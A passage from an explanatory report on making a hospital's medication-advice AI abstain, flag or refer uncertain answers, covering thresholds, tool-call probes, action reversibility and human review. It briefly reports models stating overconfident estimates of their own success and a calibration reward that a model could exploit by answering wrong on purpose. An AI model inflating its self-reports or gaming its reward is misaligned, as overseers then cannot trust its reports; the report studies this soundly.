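The method met its target, with 95.8% to 97.2% of answers containing no unsupported claim after filtering, compared with 56% to 76% before. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and in the worst case 9.7% of answers had any text left. Empty answers count as fully supported, so all the failures were non-empty answers. In that worst case, 29% to 43% of the non-empty answers had an unsupported claim. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many filtered answers are non-empty and whether they still contain enough to answer the question.

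Deletion can also make a true statement dangerous. Suppose the assistant writes, "Give 400 mg once daily. Halve the dose if kidney function is poor." The first sentence scores 0.97 and the second 0.70. With a threshold of 0.80, the system deletes the second sentence. If the patient has poor kidney function, the nurse then reads a correct general dose that is twice what this patient should get. The detector scored each sentence on its own, but the first was safe only with the second. A hospital should therefore delete a span only when nothing else depends on it. If the uncertain span is a condition, exception or warning, the system should leave it in place with a visible mark or refer the whole passage for human review.

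Omissions are harder still to detect, because a sentence that the model never wrote can't receive a score. They accounted for most of the severe errors in the specialist-advice study described at the start of this report. They are also common in notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

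Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed by one known error and asked language models to score both. The models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where 50% is chance. Changing the prompt's wording or taking a vote among several judgements didn't produce usable detection. Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The better version of this method still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

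The checklist requires some way of choosing which facts to include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a model to learn which sentences in a record matter, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. A dosing question has no transcript to compare with, but the hospital could write a fixed list of what every dosing answer must contain: dose, interval, route, maximum and any adjustment for kidney function.

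### When an accepted error is an act

An agent is a system that lets a language model use software tools, for example to search a patient record, update it or order stock. Each request to a tool is a tool call. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a failure that would be a correctable misstatement in a chatbot becomes a lasting change once the model has tools. A nurse can ignore a wrong dose on a screen, but if an agent has already entered it in the medication chart, someone has to notice and reverse it.

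Agents also build on their own mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes runs in which an early slip, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, stays in the agent's working material and the agent treats it as correct in later steps. The final result can be internally consistent but wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) manually reviewed failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that in 20% to 48% of them, earlier mistakes appeared to lead to later ones. Recovery is limited, at least in small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 79% and 96% of Qwen3-8B's runs on two benchmarks, and the model later recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

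A low score at the end of a run wouldn't show which step to fix. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied long mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 models. They restarted each failed attempt from many points to find the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict correctness gave 81% of these failed attempts a final score of at least 0.5. No single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning. Checking an agent before each consequential step is therefore safer than scoring the finished run and working backwards.

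### Setting the threshold by reversibility

Chow's rule applies to actions as well as answers. The threshold is still 1 − *c*/*L*, but *L* depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. The table gives illustrative costs for a hospital agent, assuming a check costs 5.

| Action | What happens if it is wrong | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an order for a doctor to edit | the doctor corrects it | 10 | 0.50 |
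| Add a note to the record | staff restore the earlier version | 50 | 0.90 |
| Change the active medication list | a nurse may give the dose first | 1,000 | 0.995 |
| Pay a supplier | the money may be gone | 1,000 | 0.995 |

An agent with a confidence of 0.93 could write the draft and the note, but would have to wait for approval before changing the medication list or paying anyone. The low threshold for drafts assumes that doctors read them before signing, because a draft signed unread is as dangerous as an order.

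Organisations can sort an agent's possible actions in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides them into twelve classes. It treats drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, and payments and regulatory filings as irreversible. Each agent then gets lists of permitted and prohibited classes.

An action can be irreversible even if the software has an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to the medication list meets the first two conditions if the software keeps old versions, but fails the third once a nurse has given the drug. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased work someone else had added after the agent's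 edit.

Sorting actions this way takes judgement. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their draft ratings with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft in 75 cases and was stricter in 67. The researchers' software puts any action it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class, which is a sensible default for a hospital too.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested a similar policy in a simulation. Their system multiplies each action's chance of failure by the severity of the consequence, then decides which safeguards are available based on whether the action can be reversed. It can send a reversible change to a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, and a grave irreversible one to a person. With the same amount of computing, 7.0% of runs had a harmful side effect, compared with 14.8% when the system ranked actions by uncertainty alone.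 Without the reversibility step, the rate was 15.5%.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks because the version without reversibility could use only automatic verification, which the simulation assumed would leave 42% of failures in place, compared with 4% for human approval. The policy also did no better on harm than a simpler one that sent the actions with the highest expected harm to the strongest safeguard available. The simpler policy had a harm rate of 5.8%, but it sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. The simulation supports considering an action's consequences as well as the model's confidence, and suggests that matching the safeguard to the action can reduce the number of human approvals. It can't show how much harm a real hospital would avoid.

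### Detecting wrong tool calls

A threshold for actions requires a score for each tool call. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open models on 750 tasks each and trained probes to detect wrong calls from the activations at the call's last token. They left out models that got 20% or more of the calls wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80. The probes did better on models with 70 billion parameters than on models with about 8 billion. A baseline that used token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.80 for the large models and 0.62 for the small ones.

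Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, such as a call that it can't parse or an argument of the wrong type, but it can't catch a plausible wrong value, such as 40 mg instead of 400 mg, because the format and type are correct. The most accurate model got 8.8% of calls wrong, and nearly half of those had a wrong value. The probes can help with such errors, though on a second dataset wrong values were slightly harder to detect than errors in general. The probes also generalised to types of error missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models.

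When the threshold was strict enough to catch 90% of errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on the large models and 50% to 60% on the small ones. Suppose a hospital agent built on a large model makes 1,000 calls, 100 of them wrong. At these rates, the probe would catch 90 of the wrong calls and also flag about 300 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Large model | Small model (55% false alarms) |
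|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 306 | 495 |
| Calls accepted | 604 | 415 |
| Accepted calls that are wrong | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Both figures get worse when a task takes several calls. If a task takes ten calls, and errors and flags are independent across calls, fewer than 1% of the large model's tasks would finish without a flag, and about 15% of those would still include at least one wrong call. A hospital could hardly run an agent with such a strict threshold on every call, but it could if the threshold applied only to the one or two calls in each task that change something important.

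The tests used single calls to clearly documented tools, and the researchers caution that longer conversations and closed models may give different results. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 to 0.75, so a hospital would need labelled calls from its own tools.

### How risk passes between models

Some systems divide a task among several models. In drug prescribing, one model might extract the patient's weight and kidney function, a second might calculate the dose, and a third might write the order. An error by the first model can reach the final order, but the second model may correct it. The second model may also replace a correct value with a wrong one.

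Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a detector that allows for all three cases. It starts with a score *b* for the receiving model's own output, expressed as log-odds of error. It then reads the exchange between the two models and estimates two adjustments, *δ*₀ for the case where the sender was right and *δ*₁ for the case where it was wrong. If *r* is the sender's estimated chance of error, then

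log-odds of error = *b* + (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *rδ*₁

Suppose the dose calculator's own score is −2, which means a 12% chance of error, and the model that extracted the weight has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the calculator used the weight without checking it, the adjustments might be −0.5 and +2, which would raise its risk to 15%. If it checked the weight against the record, *δ*₁ might instead be −1, which would lower its risk to 7%. An earlier method that the researchers compare with theirs could never lower a receiver's risk in response to a sender looking less reliable.

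Across three ways of connecting four models, the detector raised the AUROC for the final answer by about 0.05 on average over the baseline, but the gain was uneven. On medical exam questions, detection was close to chance when the system used the smallest model, and the earlier method did better in some settings. All the models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The detector can score the receiver's output only after it has been produced, so the hospital would have to hold the final order until the score was ready.

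### Where confidence is a weak signal

Predicting whether an agent has finished a long task correctly is much harder than judging one tool call. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software repair tasks and had a second agent built on the same model estimate whether each repair worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
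|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Rescaling could fix the overconfidence but not the ranking, which was close to chance. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident and seemed to improve the ranking for two of the three models, although with 100 tasks the differences could be luck. Estimates made during the work were no better. Confidence usually fell as the GPT and Claude agents worked, but by about the same amount whether they eventually succeeded or failed.

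Judging an agent's work in parts helps with calibration. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) break the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as that it fixed the reported bug and introduced no new ones. A language model scores each claim against the record of the run, and the system multiplies the scores as if the claims were independent. On a set of software repairs by newer agents, including GPT-5.5, this cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09 with one scoring model, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. With another scoring model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. On office workflows, the method reached an AUROC of 0.67. A hospital that relied on any of these scores to find failed tasks would miss many of them or have to check nearly every task.

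### Checks that don't rely on confidence

For such tasks, a check independent of the model is better than a stricter threshold. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes whether such a check exists among its criteria for how far to automate an action, and ranks deterministic checks and formal proofs highest. In software, the obvious check is to run the tests. The reviewing agents in the repair study could read the code but not the test results. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, but a failed test is strong evidence of a fault, however confident the model is.

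In the hospital, a rule could reject any order above the handbook's maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. It would catch a tenfold overdose even if the model repeated the same figure in every sample, but it would miss an order for 200 mg when the patient needs 400 mg, because both doses are within the limit. The agent still needs a score or a pharmacist to catch errors within the permitted range.

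*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks every action on a deny list, then lets through the low-risk actions on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The allow list matters because people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

Limits on permissions reduce the harm an error can do, while scores and rules reduce the chance that it gets through. If the ordering agent can read the chart and draft orders but not sign them, a confidently wrong dose remains a draft until a doctor signs it. A $500 spending limit similarly reduces the harm from mistaken payments if it applies to the day's total, since an agent could otherwise make the same mistaken payment many times.

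## What happens when the system declines to answer

An agent's draft order can wait in the chart for a doctor, but a nurse who has asked what dose to give still needs an answer. When the antibiotic answer scores 0.72, below the threshold, the system can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the nurse gets | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" | a notice to use the handbook | the nurse can find the answer quickly, or nobody has it |
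| Ask for missing facts | a question, such as "What is the patient's weight?" | the answer depends on something the nurse left out |
| Retrieve sources and try again | a new answer drawn from the handbook | the fact is written down where the system can search |
| Pass to a stronger model | a new answer | all the facts are there but the reasoning is hard |
| Refer | a pharmacist's answer | a correct answer exists and an error would do harm |

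### Uncertain answers and unanswerable questions

An answer is uncertain if the question has a correct answer that the model may have missed. The handbook, a stronger model or a pharmacist can then supply it. A question is unanswerable if it has no correct answer as asked. For example, if the nurse asks for a weight-based dose without giving the patient's weight, a stronger model can't calculate the dose either, and a pharmacist would first have to ask for the weight.

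*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons a question may be unanswerable, taken from AbstentionBench, a test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues. Each reason needs a different response in the hospital.

| Reason | Hospital example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | a weight-based dose with no weight | ask for the weight |
| Unclear intent | "How much insulin?" for a patient on two kinds | ask which kind |
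| False premise | the injection dose of a drug sold only as tablets | correct the premise |
| Out-of-date knowledge | a maximum dose that changed after the model's training | retrieve the current handbook |
| Nobody knows | a safe dose in pregnancy for a drug never studied there | say so, and refer for a judgement |
| Subjective | whether pain relief is worth the drowsiness | leave it to the patient and doctor |

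A confidence score can miss an unanswerable question. If a question about a drug dose omits the patient's kidney function and the model assumes it is normal every time, ten samples may all give the same dose, and the agreement score will be high. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), large models scored 0.750 to 0.779 on answerable questions, but most models scored below 0.374 on questions that lacked details or had several meanings. Telling the model to ask for missing details is only a partial fix. The benchmark's creators found that models given this instruction still tended to commit to one plausible reading.

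Correcting a premise is risky because the premise may be true. *DeclineCraft* (2026) includes questions whose answers appear only on web pages newer than the models' training data. Without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to these questions denied the premise instead of admitting ignorance. With a single search, the figure fell to 13.8%. A model that tells a nurse that a newly approved drug doesn't exist has given a wrong answer, so a hospital shouldn't count this as an abstention.

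The hospital could instead score whether the question can be answered. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters already contain much of the information needed. Just before each model's first word, they measured the difference between the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin a phrase like "I don't know". This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

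Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that push the model towards answering act in earlier layers than those that push it towards abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier that used these components' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. If the hospital had access to the model's activations, it could run such a check with its own threshold and ask for missing facts before the model writes a dose.

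### One threshold for referral and another for refusal

Answerable questions may also need two thresholds, because referral and refusal have different costs. Suppose a refusal, which leaves the nurse to look up the dose, costs 10 units, including the chance that the nurse makes a mistake. In a referral, the pharmacist spends 5 units confirming a correct answer, but 15 if the answer is wrong and the pharmacist has to work out the right dose. An accepted error costs 100, as before. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected costs are

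accept: 100(1 − *p*)

refer: 5 + 10(1 − *p*)

refuse: 10

| Confidence | Accept | Refer | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 | 5.3 | 10 | accept |
| 0.72 | 28 | 7.8 | 10 | refer |
| 0.30 | 70 | 12 | 10 | refuse |

Accepting the answer has the lowest expected cost when confidence is above 0.944, referring it to the pharmacist does between 0.50 and 0.944, and refusing to answer does below 0.50. The pharmacist's time is most useful in the middle range, where most answers only need confirming. Below 0.50, most answers would be wrong, and checking them would take longer than starting again.

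Two thresholds aren't always necessary. Refusal would never be the best option if looking up the dose cost more than 15 units, perhaps because the handbook doesn't cover the drug, and referral would never be the best option if looking it up cost less than about 5.6 units. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist catches every wrong answer.

### Why models guess

Developers can also train the model to abstain instead of imposing a threshold on its answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the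 tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they tend to favor models that guess. Adding a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

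*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximises its score by answering only when its chance of being right is above the target. The penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 at *t* = 0.9 and 0.75/0.25 = 3 at *t* = 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 | Expected score, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
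| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 0.72 | −0.12 | −1.80 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above two-thirds. The threshold of 0.95 that the hospital got from Chow's rule corresponds to a penalty of 19.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalizing errors would change which methods look good, in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut all four models' errors but lowered their scores, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini. When the question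 stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

Stating the target didn't make the models' decisions about when to answer reliable. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A hospital that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its prompt still needs a threshold outside the model. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a target, and that a single penalty doesn't reflect how some errors are more serious than others.

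### How often leading models answer when they should abstain

The best models have improved a lot on tests that penalise errors. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark of difficult factual questions in November 2025, the leading models got only slightly more right than wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67 out of 100. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable must get about 12% wrong.

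Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Fable's scores imply a rate of more than half, because out of every 100 questions, it fails to answer 21 correctly and gives a wrong answer to about 12 of those.

A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate also differs from selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is about 13% for Fable, excluding partial answers. A model that got 40% of questions right and had a 4% rate would give only 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, with a selective risk of about 6%, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

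Leading models make fewer mistakes on questions that a given text can't answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested reading comprehension on 10,000 questions. The frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable ones, and open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude but also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones, so it got 145 more questions right overall. But if answering an unanswerable question does more than about twice the harm of missing an answerable one, Claude's mistakes do less harm in total.

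### Learned and imposed abstention compared

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. For learned abstention, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. They trained four variants three times each, on targets of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested them on targets of 0.65 and 0.85. A correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t* and "I don't know" earned nothing, which is Kalai and colleagues' scale multiplied by 1 − *t*.

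Imposed abstention left the original model's answers unchanged and applied a threshold to a calibrated score. The score was either P(True) or the output of a separate selector trained on 8,000 marked answers. The tests used 2,000 trivia questions like those in training and 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. The table averages results over the two test targets and, for the trained methods, over the three runs.

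| Method | Trivia: score | Trivia: answered | Trivia: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in prompt only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Threshold on P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
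| Threshold on selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On trivia, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) threshold and got fewer of them wrong. The difference was largest at the stricter target of 0.85, where P(True) released only two of the 2,000 answers and the selector released about a fifth. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well (AUROC 0.787), but the researchers had calibrated it on trivia and didn't adjust it for NQ-Open.

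The changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, perhaps partly because training compared each response with others to the same question. If all of those responses are answers rather than abstentions, a higher target lowers every reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the best variant, raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only about two percentage points. The study used one model and a small training budget, so it doesn't rule out learned abstention. Automatic grading also marked some correct answers wrong, but correcting 40 of these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia.

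Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some rewards for stated confidence encourage deliberate errors. Suppose the reward is minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated at 0.70 confidence, earns −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated at nearly zero confidence earns more, almost 0. Adding a point for correctness fixes this by raising the honest answer's average reward to 0.49. They also prove that rewards built by combining the penalties of Kalai and colleagues over many targets avoid the problem.

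A larger comparison suggests that much of the benefit of abstention training has little to do with abstaining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, first note that comparisons are fair only at equal coverage, because any model looks more accurate if it answers only its easiest questions. They then split the effect of a method into two parts:

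errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − originally wrong answers withheld

For example, suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Training reduces the errors by a net 50, and the model then declines 300 questions, including 200 that it originally got wrong. That leaves 50 errors in 700 answers, or 7.1%. A threshold on the original model that also declined 300 questions, including 200 it got wrong, would leave 100 errors, or 14.3%, because a threshold doesn't correct any answers.

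Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. The original model had got 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy did just as well at choosing which questions to decline, at 84.6%, and TruthRL's advantage came from answering better.

They therefore trained models only to answer accurately and applied a threshold to a probe's score afterwards. They tested this method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. At equal coverage, the method's average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The modest advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and the new method was slightly worse on average for the other two.

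The clearer benefit is that moving the threshold changes how many questions the system answers without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. A threshold can make a model trained to abstain answer fewer questions, but it can't recover answers the model has declined to give. Abstention imposed by a threshold therefore better suits a hospital that wants different thresholds for different wards. However, none of these small models came near a 1% limit on errors. At TruthRL's usual coverage, about 26% of the answers the new method accepted were still wrong.

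### What declining costs

When a system declines to answer, it sometimes withholds a correct answer, and an error rate alone doesn't count that loss. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports both errors and withheld correct answers for a method that asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" among the options, and abstains if the model's choice changes. Across four small models and four tests, the method cut wrong answers from 40.3% of questions to 20.1%, but it also withheld correct answers on 9.3%, nearly one for every two errors it removed. The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one test, Qwen changed two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to other options.

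A nurse who gets no answer may also reword the question until the system gives one. If the detector catches 95% of wrong answers, a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 14% after three attempts and 23% after five. Scores for the same question tend to be correlated, so the real figures would be lower, but the threshold's measured error recall applies only to the first attempt. The same problem arises if the system keeps retrying with new sources or stronger models.

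The hospital can treat repeated questions about the same patient and drug as one case and send the second attempt to a pharmacist. It should test the threshold on the final answer after all retries. If a refusal names the missing information, such as the patient's kidney function, the nurse can add it. The system should then score the question afresh, because the new facts may have made the answer safer.

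Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 declined test questions because of Anthropic's safety policies. In one company's tests, a different model retried the refused questions. Counting the refusals as failures instead lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A hospital should record policy refusals separately, because changing the confidence threshold won't affect them.

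### Who gets declined

An average refusal rate can similarly hide refusals that are concentrated among certain patients. Suppose 900 of the hospital's 1,000 questions concern common conditions and 100 concern rare ones. The model often mistakes a rare condition for a similar common one and gives the common condition's dose with high confidence. Using one threshold for all questions might have these effects.

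| | Common conditions | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before filtering | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Answers accepted | 705 (78%) | 20 (20%) |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 5 (0.7%) | 10 (50%) |

The system declines most questions about patients with rare conditions, and the answers it accepts for them are less reliable than before. This problem is barely visible in the overall selective risk, which is 2.1%.

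In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found this effect in real classifiers. On five image and text datasets, abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and more abstention sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. The risk was greatest where a model relied on a misleading association, as in the example above. These classifiers did not write answers, but the multilingual test of gpt-6-luna described earlier also found a large gap, this one between English and Urdu.

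Separate thresholds can equalise either risk or coverage, but usually not both. In the example, no threshold makes the accepted answers about rare conditions safe, so the hospital would have to flag all 100. That adds only 20 checks and catches 10 errors. To equalise coverage, the hospital would have to accept about 58 more answers about rare conditions, of which about 22 would be wrong. A hospital concerned with safety should equalise risk first, then address the lost coverage in other ways.

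Jones and colleagues addressed this by training the model to be about equally accurate for each group before any abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. A hospital that buys its model usually can't retrain it, but it can give the model better sources on rare conditions and measure coverage and selective risk for each group. It can also send flagged questions about rare conditions to a pharmacist instead of refusing them. The earlier cost calculation supports this, because a nurse will find doses for rare conditions harder to look up, so a refusal does more harm.

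## What human review adds and where it fails

The strict setting sends 455 of every 1,000 answers to a pharmacist, and about four in five of those are correct. Checking all 455 takes 38 hours at five minutes each. The European hospital handles about 3,000 conversations a month, so checking would take up most of one pharmacist's working time there.

If the hospital has fewer hours for review, the threshold depends on staffing. The hospital sorts a typical batch of answers from least to most confident and sets the threshold at the *B*th answer, where *B* is the number that reviewers can read. If the batch contains *W* wrong answers and *B* is smaller than *W*, at least a fraction 1 − *B*/*W* of the errors go unreviewed, because reviewers who read *B* answers can see at most *B* errors. With 100 errors and time for 60 reviews, at least 40% of the errors go unreviewed, even with a perfect detector.

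If a flagged answer is still awaiting review when the nurse needs a dose, the system can withhold it and refer the nurse to the handbook. The hospital should decide this in advance, because releasing overdue answers unreviewed amounts to lowering the threshold on the busiest days.

When people can check only some of a model's answers, checking the low-confidence ones improves results more than checking a random selection. Dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested this on tweets that a disaster manager might need to see. Language models classified the tweets and chose a fixed number for a person to check. The combined model and human classifications were better than when the tweets to check were chosen at random. Asking the model for a confidence score for each tweet was more reliable than asking it to pick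 tweets from a long list, because it sometimes picked the wrong number from the list.

### Which answers to check first

The answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by this score instead:

review value = chance of error × ease of correction × seriousness / cost of review

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of overstating how widely a finding applies, and another has a 60% chance of containing a wrong number. With Park and colleagues' weights, the first scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16 and the second scores 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.60. A reviewer would check the second answer first, because the source gives the correct number.

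The test of this idea used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review 20%. That allowed only 144 reviews, so at least 216 of the 360 errors (60%) went unreviewed.

| Order of review | Errors not reviewed | Errors left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

Under both rankings, nearly every answer reviewed was wrong. But only about 43 of the errors found by ranking on risk alone could be corrected from the source material, compared with about 102 when ranking by review value.

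The experiment had no human reviewers. A program made the errors by altering correct answers, and fixed rules decided, mostly by error type, which ones counted as repairable. The weights for ease of correction were guesses, and the advantage disappeared when Park and colleagues raised the two numbers behind each weight by 0.2. Weighted by seriousness, the share of errors left unreviewed was 0.668 when answers were ranked by review value, compared with 0.549 when they were ranked by risk alone. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, no answer that overstated a finding was selected for review.

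A hospital should replace ease of correction in the score with the chance that a review prevents harm, because a pharmacist who can't correct a doubtful dose can still stop the nurse from giving it.

### A threshold for reviewers who miss errors

Chow's rule assumed that every flagged case ends with the right dose. Suppose instead that reviewers miss a share *m* of the wrong answers they check. Accepting an answer with probability *p* of being correct still costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Flagging it now costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*mL*, because some errors get through after the hospital has paid for the check. Accepting is cheaper when

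*p* > 1 − *c* / [*L*(1 − *m*)]

This is the same as flagging an answer when (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L*/*c* is more than 1. That expression is the review-value score with the chance of preventing harm in place of ease of correction. If a check costs a twentieth as much as an error, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.929 when reviewers miss 30% of errors, and to zero when they miss 95%, because no check is then worth its cost.

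When reviewers are worse, the formula gives a lower threshold only because review is less useful. The model's answers are no safer than before. The costs of the hospital's three settings show this, with *L* = 100 and *c* = 5.

| Per 1,000 answers | Lenient | Threshold 0.80 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted without review | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors that reviewers miss (30%) | 18 | 24 | 28.5 |
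| Errors that staff use | 58 | 44 | 33.5 |
| Cost with perfect reviewers | 4,525 | 3,300 | 2,775 |
| Cost with these reviewers | 6,325 | 5,700 | 5,625 |

The strict setting still costs least, but its cost has doubled. A pharmacist has already reviewed 85% of the errors that staff go on to use, so a detector that caught every error would prevent only 3.5 more of them. Halving the reviewers' miss rate would prevent 14. The hospital could spend three more units on each review to achieve this and still save money.

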